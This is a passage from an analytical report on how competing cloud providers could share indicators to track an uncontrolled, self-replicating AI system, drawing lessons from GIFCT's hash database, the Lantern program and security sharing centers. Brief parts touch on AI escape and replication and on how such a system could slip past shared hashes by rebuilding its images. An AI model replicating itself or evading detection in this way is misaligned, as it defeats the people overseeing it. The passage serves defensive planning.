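Their own method lets a hub find the shared addresses without reading the rest. Suppose the hub should report an address only if at least three institutions have seen it. The institutions agree on a key that the hub does not have. The key and an address together determine a secret curve that passes through zero. For every address in its log, each institution sends the hub one point on that address's curve. The hub takes three points, each from a different institution, and works out the curve that joins them. This curve passes through zero if all three points came from the same address, and almost never does otherwise. The hub then tells those institutions which of their points matched, and they look up the address themselves.

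Arpaci and colleagues tested this on real CANARIE logs from 33 institutions, the largest with 144,045 addresses. It took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have needed several days. The difference matters because more than 40% of attacks spread to a second institution within an hour, according to an analysis they cite by the security company Risk Analytics.

The fast version depends on the hub staying honest. If one institution gave it the key, the hub could compute the points for all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and read the logs. A second version avoids this by dividing the key among several holders, but it requires more communication.

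Cloud providers would have to compare their records with A's short list rather than copy the CANARIE test. An outside address that opens connections to several universities is unusual, but machines at every cloud contact the same software download sites, and those addresses would pass any threshold. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that, in all earlier methods for three or more parties, the amount of data grows with the largest list, even if another party has only a few items. Published tests can also use small lists. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) covers five parties with up to 65,536 items each, or ten parties with up to 128.

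With protected hardware, A and B would trust a processor instead of a hub's staff. Processors that encrypt memory so the machine's owner cannot read it can also sign a statement identifying the program that is running. A and B would inspect the comparison program, confirm from the statement that it is the one running, and then send their records encrypted. The program would compare the records at close to normal speed, release the matches and delete everything else.

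The companies would still have to trust the chip's maker and their own reading of the program. Researchers have broken such protections several times, often with physical access to the machine. The machine would have to be in somebody's data center, and A might not be comfortable with it being in B's. Ion and colleagues list a trusted third party and isolated machines as alternatives that companies may find less acceptable than cryptography, or unacceptable. For a group of competitors, though, a neutral hub with a plain list is probably the quickest option to set up, if A sends only indicators it is willing to show everyone.

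### How many matches would be right

All these methods produce the same matches, and most of the matches may be wrong. Suppose three of B's 20 million accounts belong to the system, and A has an indicator that matches all three but also matches one innocent account in 100,000. The indicator would match about 200 innocent accounts, and an error rate that low would be good for most of the indicators in A's list.

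At an error rate of one in 100,000, the indicator falsely matches about 200 of the 20 million innocent accounts. B therefore gets about 203 matches, of which three, or about 1.5%, are right. The share is this low, even though the indicator is rarely wrong, because innocent accounts outnumber the system's by almost seven million to one. If an investigator needs 15 minutes for each match, checking the whole list takes about 51 hours.

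If B also requires a match on a second indicator with the same error rate, and the two errors are independent, each of the 200 innocent accounts has a one in 100,000 chance of matching the second indicator too. The expected number of false matches falls to 0.002, or one false match in every 500 such searches.

Requiring two indicators also makes B more likely to miss part of the system. Suppose each indicator has an 80% chance of being present on each of the system's accounts, again independently. B would have about a 51% chance of finding all three accounts with one indicator, but only 26% if it required both. B can reduce this problem by checking the accounts that match both indicators first, then those that match only one.

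Independence here means that an innocent account that matches the first indicator is no more likely than any other innocent account to match the second. The general formula for the expected number of false matches is

N × p₁ × p₂|₁

where N is the number of innocent accounts, p₁ is the chance that one of them matches the first indicator, and p₂|₁ is the chance that an account which has already matched the first also matches the second. The figure of 0.002 comes from setting p₂|₁ to one in 100,000. If it is really one in ten, B should expect 20 false matches, which is 10,000 times as many.

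This can easily happen. Suppose a software company has 50 accounts at B, one per team. All the teams build their machines from the same image and send their traffic through the same company gateway. If A's indicators are that image and an address that the gateway contacts every day, all 50 accounts match both. B then has 53 accounts to look at, and fewer than 6% of them belong to the system. A third indicator, such as a maintenance contractor's SSH key, would not help if the teams shared that too.

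Combining indicators is safer when they have little reason to occur together in innocent accounts, as with an SSH key and a payment card. When A counts how many of its unrelated customers share each indicator, it can also count how many match both, instead of multiplying two error rates. Even if A finds no such matches among 10 million accounts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10 million, which would mean six false matches at B. B's customers may also differ from A's, so B should check how its matches are related before it suspends anyone. If 50 of the 53 accounts have had the same billing contact for four years, they probably belong to an ordinary company.

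## What hash databases for abusive and terrorist content achieved

Competing internet companies have shared hashes of child abuse images since about 2009, and of terrorist pictures and videos since the late 2010s. They share the hashes as a plain list, usually kept by a hub, and have done so long enough to leave a public record.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that grew out of an alliance of technology companies, runs one of these lists. When a reviewer at company A decides that a video is terrorist propaganda, A adds the video's hash to the list, with a label for the type of content. If someone uploads the same video to company B, B's software computes its hash, finds it on the list and passes the upload to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirms the match, B applies its own rules. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026),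 adding a hash never triggers automatic action on another member's service, and the companies exchange no data about users.

### How a perceptual hash works

An exact hash matches only identical copies, but people who repost a banned picture often resize it or save it in another format, sometimes to avoid detection. GIFCT therefore accepts perceptual hashes as well as exact ones.

The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It converts a picture to grayscale, scales it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each part, producing a list of 144 numbers. The software counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their lists is below a set threshold. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA and has not published every detail of how it works.

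PDQ is easier to check because Facebook released its code in 2019. It works like this:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of gray and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest.
3. It finds the median of the 256 strengths, then writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. These 256 bits are the hash.
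4. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions in which their hashes differ.

If hashes had eight bits, 10110010 and 10010110 would differ in two positions. For the full 256-bit hashes, a common threshold for a match is 31 differing positions. Unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128, because each bit agrees by chance about half the time.

Resizing or compressing a picture mainly affects fine detail, which PDQ ignores. A heavy crop or a wide border shifts the broad patterns and can push the picture past the threshold. A company could raise the threshold to catch more edited copies, but that would also catch more innocent pictures. Pictures with very little detail, such as a blank wall, cause false matches at almost any threshold, so PDQ computes a quality score that companies can use to exclude them.

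### Lists of child abuse images

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs a platform through which companies and child-protection groups share hashes. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they find it, though federal law doesn't require them to look for it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps its own hash list. It made all its PhotoDNA hashes available on NCMEC's platform under an agreement described in IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

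At the end of 2025, the British list held 3,224,085 hashes and had 54 subscribing members, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A person views every image and video and grades its severity, and a separate team checks the grade. The charity's staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, about 1,400 a day, and 317,101 of them were new to the list.

The grades are compatible with the law in five English-speaking countries and with a standard set by Interpol, the international police organization. The IWF says that material meeting Interpol's standard is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Some pictures are still hard to judge. A 17-year-old may look like an adult, and the charity has to be certain of the person's age before it asks a website to remove the picture. It often relies on police records of identified victims to confirm the age.

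IWF says data centers and hosting companies use the list, so the method is not limited to social media. The totals measure how much material people have reviewed, so outsiders can't use them to work out how many uploads the 54 subscribers blocked.

### GIFCT's database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and it began operating independently two years later. Its database held 200,000 hashes in October 2019, according to Vice's *The German Synagogue Shooter's Twitch Video Didn't Go Viral. Here's Why*, and about 2.4 million at the end of 2025.

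The number of distinct items is much smaller, because GIFCT counts files that look the same or nearly the same to a person as one item. It reported about 408,000 items for 2024 and about the same number for 2025, when the total included 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in between, so most of the growth probably came from new versions of material it already covered.

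The many versions of content from a single attack can add thousands of hashes to the database. Content from the killers of a man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, or about 5% of the database. An attacker livestreamed a stabbing near Moscow on December 16, 2025, and the database held 6,652 hashes related to it by the end of that month.

Each hash must have a reason for inclusion. About 92% carry a label for the behavior involved. Of those, three-quarters are labeled for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for credible threats of imminent attack. About 13% of all hashes have a label for a particular attack, and one hash can carry both kinds of label.

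GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, joined that year, and X left. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use its hash database or are connecting to it. They include Google and Microsoft, which both run large clouds, but not Anthropic or GitHub. GIFCT says that these members focus mainly on content that users post, which differs from what a cloud customer runs on a rented machine.

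### The emergency mode

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A user reported the video 29 minutes after the stream began, and by then supporters had downloaded it and made at least 800 edited versions, according to Vice. At least 300,000 copies got back onto Facebook within 24 hours.

GIFCT responded with an emergency procedure, the *Content Incident Protocol*. It can be used only if a real attack has taken place, the attacker or an accomplice filmed it, the video shows murder or attempted murder, and the video is spreading on members' services or looks certain to reach them. GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies, formally decides whether to activate the protocol. GIFCT then alerts all members and the affected government, and members can add hashes of the attacker's material under a dedicated label.

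The protocol became part of a wider Incident Response Framework, which had lower levels for attacks with no such video or with unclear facts. GIFCT counted seven activations of the framework in 2024, only four of which opened the database to new hashes. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced the levels with three types of response, and only the Perpetrator Content Incident opens the database. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 activations in 2025 and 28 in 2026 up to November 10. Ten of those 28 opened the database.

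| Attack | Starting point | Activation | Distinct items added before GIFCT ended the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | GIFCT learned of the video at about 9:15 a.m. Pacific time | 10:09 a.m. the same day | 36 videos |
| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | Shooting began at 2:30 p.m. | 4:52 p.m. the same day | About 870 |
| Louisville, Kentucky, April 2023 | Shooting the same morning | 12:02 p.m. | 1 video (3 hashes) |
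| San Diego, California, May 2026 | Attack on May 18 | 11:18 a.m. on May 19 | About 110 |
| Montreal, Canada, June 2026 | Attack on June 22 | 5:38 a.m. on June 23 | About 6 |

After the Halle attack, the Board took about 54 minutes to act once GIFCT knew of the video, according to GIFCT's timeline (2019). Members had already started talking to each other more than four hours before that, when nobody was sure a video existed. In Buffalo, the activation came 2 hours and 22 minutes after the first shots, based on the start time in *Agnostic About Extremism* by ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism.

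GIFCT (2023), GIFCT (2026) and the summary in GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) do not give the time when staff learned of the videos from Louisville, San Diego and Montreal, respectively. The overnight gaps in the two most recent cases may therefore mean that the Board was slow, or only that the video surfaced late. An activation also only opens the list, and the published summaries don't give the time of the first hash or how long each member took to start checking for it.

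### How much the emergency mode helped

GIFCT called the Halle material "significantly less impactful online" than the Christchurch video. The Halle video also started with a much smaller audience, so it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the protocol. Only five people watched the attack live on Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, and about 2,200 saw the recording before Twitch removed it, according to The Washington Times (2019). Twitch removed it before the Board acted. Outsiders couldn't check the protocol's effect because the companies kept their data on the video's spread secret, as reported in *Germany shooting*.

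The Buffalo attack was a harder test. Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes of the start of the attack, but copies soon had more than three million views on other sites, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. Facebook and Twitter were both founding members of GIFCT, but some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours, and clips were still on Twitter more than 24 hours after the attack.

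Part of the trouble was that a video hash does not match a link, so a member could block every copy of the video on its own service and still carry links to copies elsewhere. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add hashes of web addresses and of attackers' manifestos in PDF form, but its *Incident Response* (2022) acknowledges that neither was in place for Buffalo. At the end of 2025, GIFCT's count of the database still listed only images, videos and PDF texts, and it planned for a 2026 working group to look at sharing web addresses. Cloud providers that waited for an emergency to agree on a new type of indicator would probably be far too late.

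Edited copies also got through. Four days after the Halle attack, somebody uploaded a neo-Nazi propaganda video to YouTube that contained a clip of the attacker's footage. The Counter Extremism Project asked how this was possible if YouTube was checking uploads against the footage's hash. A system that compares whole videos has difficulty detecting a short clip inside a longer one, though YouTube may have missed it for other reasons.

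GIFCT doesn't treat its totals as a measure of success. After the Buffalo attack, it wrote that the count of 870 items measures how many versions people made, not how often anyone uploaded or watched them.

### Criticism of shared lists

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls arrangements like GIFCT "content cartels". She worries that a few big companies decide what is forbidden, smaller ones adopt their decisions, and the public can't see the list or the reasoning. A list of hashes is harder to check than a list of titles would be, because nobody can tell from a hash what the picture was.

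GIFCT replies that every member judges a match under its own policies. It also says in *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022) that only technology companies have access. This addresses fears of government censorship, but it also means that regulators can't inspect the list by accessing the database.

One company's mistake can reach every other member that uses the database. Members can mark a hash as wrongly labeled or wrongly included, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, but it is weak evidence that the list is accurate because it covers so few hashes. Members also cannot recheck some of the hashes they contributed, because they delete the original files when their retention periods end. GIFCT says a member may then withdraw the hash, but does not say it must.

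B's reviewer is the main safeguard against such mistakes, and a fairly good one, because the reviewer can check B's own copy of the file. Review works less well if B receives so many matches that its reviewers approve them out of habit.

A member could also misuse the list deliberately. Plaintiffs in the US alleged in 2022 that OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, had used the database to get its competitors' content and accounts censored on Instagram. Facebook and OnlyFans both said the claims had no merit. A cloud provider could misuse shared indicators in a similar way, by submitting a false one that leads a rival to suspend paying customers.

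The scope of the database has also widened. At first it covered only images and videos from organizations on a United Nations sanctions list of groups linked to Al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT (2021) explained that sharing hashes was sensitive and needed a definition everyone accepted. GIFCT added attackers' own videos in 2019, and later their manifestos and branded propaganda. It defends the expansion partly on the grounds that a list built around Islamist groups misses other violent extremists. That seems fair, but glorification is now by far the largest category, and deciding what counts as glorification takes more judgment than checking whether an organization is on a list.

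Outside checks on this work are limited. GIFCT publishes a yearly transparency report and holds debriefings with governments and civil-society groups after the most serious incidents. Researchers from START, an American terrorism-research consortium, led a review of the database in 2024 as part of a GIFCT working group. None of these efforts has produced a public error rate. Even basic counts can differ. The 2024 transparency report lists seven activations for that year, but GIFCT's running list has five, omitting those for Mumbai and Aleppo.

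### What carries over to a running workload

A shared hash is useful only if the same file turns up again somewhere else. This happens constantly with an attack video because supporters keep reposting it, so each version that one member adds is likely to reach another member soon. An AI system has no such reason to keep its files the same. If all its machines run one unchanged container image, the image's digest works much like the hash of a video. But if the system rebuilds the image on each machine, each digest may appear only once, and A could add thousands of them without helping B.

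Providers would also find it harder to agree on what is forbidden. A child abuse image is illegal almost everywhere, and a reviewer who opens the file can usually confirm what it is. The closest parallel to such an image is a stolen private model. SSH keys and open-weight models are not forbidden, and B's reviewer may find only ordinary software on the machine behind a match. The reviewer would then have to work out who controls the machine and what it is doing.

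Providers could define an uncontrolled AI system in advance, as GIFCT did for terrorist content. The definition would need to cover evidence about the operator and the system's behavior, and provider A might not be sure that its 12 machines met it.

Members of the hash databases can also scan what they host. A social network already processes every upload, so computing a hash adds little work. A cloud provider can likewise scan the images, keys and sign-up details it holds itself, but normally not the files on a customer's disk. Data centers that use the IWF's list similarly cannot scan storage that a customer has encrypted.

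The timing of the check would be worth copying. Members compare a file with the list when somebody uploads it, and a cloud provider could likewise compare the key, image and registration details whenever a customer opens an account or starts a machine. B would then catch machines the system rented after A's warning, but would still have to search its old records for machines already running.

These databases contain no user data, which is harder to achieve when cloud providers share threat indicators. GIFCT can tell members that a hash has no link to the person who uploaded the file, but several of A's best indicators are useful because they are linked to a user.

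The rules and procedures around the list are probably the most reusable part. Competitors signed an information-sharing agreement and accepted a code of conduct before they got access. They agreed on who could declare an emergency, ran practice exercises, and let each member decide for itself how to handle a match. With this in place, a board of rival companies could act within an hour of learning about the Halle video. But one copy in Air and colleagues' chain of self-replicating models also took about an hour, and GIFCT's members had the easier task of looking for a file they could all recognize.

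GIFCT has found that hashes are not enough even for its own purpose. Investigators from its member companies compared their work during part of 2025 and reported that extremists now divide their activities among several services, so each company sees only a fragment. Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, writes that GIFCT should therefore look for ways to share indicators other than hashes, with safeguards and advice from human-rights groups. GIFCT has already drawn up a new non-disclosure agreement to prepare for this.

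## What Lantern shows about sharing account identifiers

Lantern is the closest existing parallel to A's search, because its members share account details, such as usernames and email addresses, as well as file hashes. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual exploitation, launched it in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. Lantern's word for an indicator is "signal".

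The people Lantern's members look for often use several services at once. An offender may meet a child in a game and continue the conversation in a private messaging app, or store illegal pictures with one company and post links to them on another company's site.

In Lantern's pilot, the file-storage company MEGA gave Meta links to confirmed child abuse material. Meta investigated activity connected with the links and removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*. A company can therefore use a signal about a file to find accounts, even if nobody sends it an account name.

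### The path of one signal

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* sets out the procedure, which has changed little since the launch.

1. Detect. A company finds activity on its own service that breaks its rules on child sexual exploitation.
2. Act at home. It deals with the account first, with anything from a warning to a permanent ban, and reports illegal activity to NCMEC or another authority.
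3. Tag. An employee checks the signal and adds at least one tag from a shared list of offenses. The company also has to state how severe the violation is and whether somebody has reviewed it.
4. Upload. The signal goes into ThreatExchange, a platform that Meta built for sharing threat information and lends to Lantern for free. Members can use a web page or connect their own software through a programming interface.
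5. Review. Other members choose which signals to look up. If one leads to something on their own service, they investigate it under their own rules.
6. Act. A member that finds a violation takes action and reports it to the authorities if it is illegal.
7. Give feedback. Members can record how they used the signal and what came of it.

This is close to the procedure A would follow, except that Lantern's members act on their own services before they share anything. That order makes sense when a company wants to stop an offender from contacting children on its service. But if A shut down its 12 machines first, the system or its operator would have time to change keys and addresses at B, C and D before anyone there started looking.

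Lantern also has examples of the second pass that A's search may need. In one case from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Meta shared signals about a user in Brazil, including a MEGA link. After a reviewer at MEGA confirmed that the link led to abuse material, the company disabled it and closed four accounts. MEGA then found more related accounts and sent new signals back through Lantern. In another case, Meta shared usernames from the chat service Discord, and Roblox, a games company, used them to find new accounts linked to a user it had already banned.

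### Joining and staying in

A company cannot join Lantern just by asking for a login. It has to show that it has:

- staff who can review signals by hand
- public rules against child exploitation
- a privacy policy that explains when it shares data for safety reasons
- a way to report to NCMEC or a similar body
- an appeals process for users
- internal procedures for sharing and using signals
- adequate data protection and security

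Existing members also see the application. The company then signs a legal agreement with all the other members, and the Tech Coalition can remove the company if it breaks the terms.

Every year, members have to train the staff who use Lantern, answer a survey about their legal compliance and assess how they protect the data. In 2024, 25 of the 26 members passed, and the other had to leave. In 2025, 30 of 31 passed, and the other had joined too late in December to take part. Lantern seems to enforce these checks to some extent, though they rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

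Under Lantern's agreement, members can share a signal only if it relates to child sexual exploitation and sharing it is lawful, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the company's public terms. A could not use Lantern to share its own indicators, even if every large cloud provider were a member. The providers would need a separate agreement with a different purpose.

Old signals have to be removed from Lantern's database, and the Tech Coalition sets different time limits for different types of signal. It does not publish these limits, but says it considers how sensitive the data is and what harm could follow from removing it too early. Cloud providers would also need to set one limit for IP addresses and another for SSH keys.

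Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, of which 453 were account details. These removals can't be used as an error rate because they include both expired signals and signals that a company decided did not belong in Lantern. Members can remove only the signals they uploaded. If one member finds that another's signal is wrong, it can leave feedback but has to wait for the other to remove the signal.

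### Sending signals to selected members

In 2024 the Tech Coalition began letting members share a signal with chosen partners instead of the whole group. With a similar feature, A could send each of its three IP addresses only to the provider that holds it.

Two members also tested sharing usernames directly. One had noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling other users to contact them on the other member's service under particular usernames. It confirmed those usernames and sent them to the other member, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them.

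That rate is much higher than in B's example, where only three of the 203 matches were right. But the first company already knew which service the offenders were using and their usernames there, so the second company did not have to compare a list with millions of unrelated accounts. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames the test covered or how long the second company took. It also does not explain the other 26.5%, which could include innocent people, accounts that no longer existed and accounts the company had already closed.

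Provider A would be in a similar position if its machines held a login name for an account at provider B. An SSH key is a harder case because it might be in use anywhere, and Lantern has published no success rate for signals sent to everyone.

Financial companies use Lantern under tighter rules. They had their own database in the pilot, and they can receive signals but not contribute any. A technology company could share a case with them only if the case had a confirmed financial element, such as a payment. Early results suggested that signals were more useful when they included the date and amount of a known transaction. Adding these details to A's card record could also help. Even without a shared card token, a payment company could use the date and amount to look for the transaction and perhaps find payments to other cloud providers.

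### What members shared and found

The totals come from Lantern's three yearly reports. The first column also covers the two-year pilot.

| | To the end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals uploaded | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Web addresses (URLs) | 277,197 | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 299,902 | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Account details | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 36,197 | 367 | 32,729 |
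| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| URLs acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Companies that reported results | Not stated | 10 | 26 |

The total number of signals in Lantern more than tripled in 2025, but the number of account details fell by 87%. Account details made up 18% of all signals in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. Lantern therefore grew mainly as a list of files and links, and the hash databases had already shown that such a list was possible.

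The Tech Coalition acknowledges the fall in shared account details and wants members to upload several signals about each person, so that others have more chances of a match. It doesn't explain the fall. A large member may have stopped uploading in bulk, or companies may have become more careful with personal data. In 2024 the Tech Coalition was encouraging smaller, higher-quality uploads, which could explain part of the fall. Outsiders can't determine the cause because the reports don't break the figures down by company.

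Membership is also a poor measure of how much companies share. At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, of which 23 met the Tech Coalition's standard for engagement. A company can meet the standard by regularly uploading signals, commenting on other companies' signals or reporting results. Only 15 companies shared signals, up from eight in 2024. Three members were financial companies that cannot contribute signals, so about half of those that could share did.

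Members do not have to report their results, so the Tech Coalition calls the 31,504 accounts Lantern's "minimum confirmed impact" (another page of the same report gives 31,485). The true number may well be higher, because some companies that acted on signals probably didn't keep count.

The number of accounts fell by more than two-thirds, even though the number of companies reporting results rose from ten for 2024 to 26 for 2025. Voluntary reporting does not easily explain this drop, since more reports should have raised the count if nothing else had changed. Members may have found fewer accounts because they had fewer account details to work with. Or one or two big companies may have supplied most of the 2024 total and then changed how they used signals or counted results. We can't tell from these figures whether Lantern became more or less effective.

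Dividing the 31,504 accounts by the 6,941 account details does not show that each detail exposed four or five offenders, because links and hashes also lead to accounts, one signal can lead to several, and signals from earlier years can still produce matches. The reports do not include how many signals members looked up, how many matched or how many matches were false. A cloud provider would need those numbers to estimate how much work it would face.

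The totals leave out signals that match accounts the receiving company has already removed, as happened at Roblox and Discord in 2025. These matches don't count as new results, but they show the company that its own detection is working. The Tech Coalition plans to start recording them.

### How quickly members act

None of the three reports gives a measured delay from upload to action, though the case studies use words like "rapidly". In the Brazilian case, police intervened while the suspect was on a live call, but they were acting on Meta's report to the authorities. The Tech Coalition does not say when Discord and MEGA acted on their signals.

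There is better evidence about how members connect to Lantern. They can use a programming interface, which lets their own software upload signals and search for matches, or a web page, where a person has to look for matches. In 2024, two companies had fully integrated the interface, 19 used the web page and five had not finished getting access. A year later, five had fully integrated the interface, 22 used the web page and four had not finished getting access.

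Lantern members uploaded about 2,700 signals a day in 2025, far too many for most companies to check by hand. But only about 19 a day were account details, and a small team could probably look up all of them. A cloud provider that received a few keys and addresses in an emergency could search for them without an elaborate connection, as long as someone on duty saw the message.

Like GIFCT's database, Lantern does not include automated enforcement, but the receiving company can still automate the search. B's software could look for A's SSH key within seconds of receiving it and pass any match to a person, who would decide whether to suspend the customer.

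Some signals arrive too late to be useful. The Tech Coalition wants members to prioritize recent events, because companies may already have found and dealt with older activity. Offenders also change their methods, so older signals may stop working. But one new member in 2024 compared old signals with recent high-risk conversations on its service and found several users discussing the abuse of their own children. Most of what A holds would be much less useful after a similar delay.

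Investigators talked to each other when a case needed more than a database entry. In 2024, Meta shared signals about a Nigerian sextortion network (a group that blackmails people with intimate pictures) with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The two companies then held a call to discuss the context, and Snap shared its own findings. Cloud providers A and B would probably do the same, and it would be faster if their investigators had already met.

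Joining Lantern takes much longer than sharing signals through it. Changes in 2024 cut the time needed to start a new member by nearly five weeks, so it must have taken longer than that before. The financial pilot began in August 2024, but the technology companies that had volunteered did not start sending signals until the last quarter of the year. If provider D is not a member when A finds its machines, it is unlikely to join in time to help.

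The Tech Coalition said it would collect results in ThreatExchange throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey, and would keep a more systematic record of urgent joint investigations. If those records include the time of each step, they could provide the first real measurement of how fast competitors act on one another's account signals.

### Cloud companies in Lantern

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also sells cloud services, had joined Lantern by the end of 2025 but was not contributing regularly. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, used signals from Meta to find several accounts on Xbox, its games service. None of the published cases involves a machine that a customer had rented.

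File-sharing services are probably the regular contributors most similar to cloud providers, and they share a lot of account data. In 2025 they supplied 2,973 of the 3,847 signals about people who distribute abuse material. All but 52 of the 3,847 were account details, so file-sharing services must have supplied at least 2,921 of those, or 42% of all the account details that members shared that year. Companies that store customers' data can evidently give competitors information about some of those customers. As with the hash databases, though, MEGA's reviewer could confirm a match by opening the file, and B's investigator often could not.

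In October 2025 the Tech Coalition started a group on the hosting and distribution of abuse material. The group is for cloud hosts, domain providers, messaging services and email companies, whose investigators review a sample of signals and meet to ask questions and compare what they have seen. The Tech Coalition has not published separate results for the group, but the meetings give investigators from competing hosting companies a regular chance to discuss particular accounts.

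Lantern has kept growing. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists 35 members, including OpenAI. 24matins' *Lantern accueille TikTok US pour renforcer la lutte contre les abus* (2026) reports that TikTok's US business joined in September 2026. For 2026, the Tech Coalition also planned a group for companies that offer AI services, but the group's focus is child abuse, not runaway software.

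### Risks to users

Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned a study from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) supports the program's aim but warns that sharing between companies can make one company's mistake much worse. The Tech Coalition said it had already carried out nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or looking into the other ten.

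One of BSR's concerns was that signals can lack context. A company may upload a phrase that was clearly sinister in the original conversation, and another company may find the same phrase in a harmless one. Some members told BSR that the information attached to signals was often not enough to understand or trust them. But adding more context can mean sharing more of people's private messages.

Members now have to tag every signal and state its severity, and the groups that started in 2025 let investigators ask each other about cases. But context was still a problem. Financial companies had trouble getting enough of it in the pilot, and the Tech Coalition again listed it as a priority in the 2025 report. A could avoid some of this difficulty because B mostly needs technical context, such as when a machine contacted an address and what it was running. Those facts reveal less about a person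 than a private conversation does.

BSR also expected the program's scope to widen. Companies do not agree on a definition of grooming, for example, and BSR worried that political pressure could lead some of them to share signals about transgender health in the name of child safety. The Tech Coalition's main protection against this is the shared list of tags, since a signal without a suitable tag should not be in the database. The coalition also asked BSR to review the financial pilot and the sharing of signals about AI-generated abuse material.

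No published evidence shows the misuse that BSR described, but the scope has widened in other ways. In 2023 the rules did not allow companies to share any information about children or teenage users, apart from hashes of abuse material. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for sharing signals about minors who are the main perpetrators. Companies must check with extra care that sharing is necessary, add a special tag and send the signal only to the company concerned. The precautions seem sensible, and some of the cases were very serious, but an exclusion that looked firm at the launch lasted about two years. Cloud providers that agreed to share indicators only for uncontrolled AI systems might later face similar pressure to include spammers, cryptocurrency miners or customers who evade export controls.

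Appeals are harder to fix. If several companies close a person's accounts because of one bad signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately and may not know that the decisions are connected. Every Lantern member must have an appeals process, and a company that finds its own signal no longer applies must remove it and tell the Tech Coalition. The published rules do not describe a joint appeal or any duty on the other companies to review their decisions after a signal is removed.

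A wrongly suspended cloud customer could lose more than a social-media user would. A business that keeps its main systems at B and its backups at C might lose both at once if B and C acted on the same indicator from A. The providers could reduce this risk by recording which of them acted on each indicator, so that when A withdrew one, those providers would have to review the suspension.

Each company's independent review is supposed to prevent such errors, but BSR thought that some members might act on signals without checking them and that the rule would be hard to enforce. The Tech Coalition responded with yearly training and compliance checks. BSR also recommended publishing the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals, but none of the three reports includes either figure. When the Tech Coalition replied to BSR in 2023, it was still only considering outside audits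 and access for researchers, and its later reports do not mention either taking place.

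## Sharing centers, automated feeds and the AI industry's exchanges

Neither GIFCT nor Lantern would carry A's indicators, because their agreements cover only terrorist content and child abuse. Security teams have older channels for sharing evidence of hacking, and the AI industry has been building its own since 2025. A needs a channel that reaches the right people at B, C and D within hours and whose rules let A share the indicators it has.

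### How a sharing center works

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a member organization through which companies in one sector exchange security information. The US government began encouraging industries to set them up in 1998. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and now has several thousand member firms in dozens of countries. Technology companies announced their own center, IT-ISAC, in January 2001. Its founding members included Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which all run clouds today.

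A member's analyst typically submits an indicator through the center's website, by email or directly from the company's software. The center's staff check it, add anything they know about the attacker and send it to the other members. Members can usually ask the center to leave out their name. A could do this if it didn't want its rivals to know it had hosted the system, but then B's investigators couldn't phone A with a question.

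Banks used FS-ISAC in an emergency in 2012 and 2013, when attackers overwhelmed the websites of dozens of US financial companies with junk traffic, much of it from web servers they had hacked. They attacked different banks at different times, so the first victims could tell the others where the traffic came from and what it looked like. Every bank had good reason to take part, since it might be attacked next. If cloud provider A has already shut down its own part of a system, it gains less by telling provider B, although the part still running at B could later rent new machines from A.

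A smaller center might suit cloud providers better. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) describes a center that eight US communications companies launched in May 2026 to overcome the blind spots in each company's defenses. The companies' heads of security make up its first board. Eight companies can agree on rules and get to know one another's investigators more easily than several thousand can. But there seems to be no ISAC for cloud providers alone, and a small company that rents out GPUs may not belong to any center.

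A's message could also reach the wrong department. The people who read ISAC alerts usually protect their company's own network, while a separate abuse team investigates customers. If B's network defenders received A's SSH key, they might search employees' computers, find nothing and close the case. A would have to ask B in the message to search its customers' records.

### Limits on passing a message on

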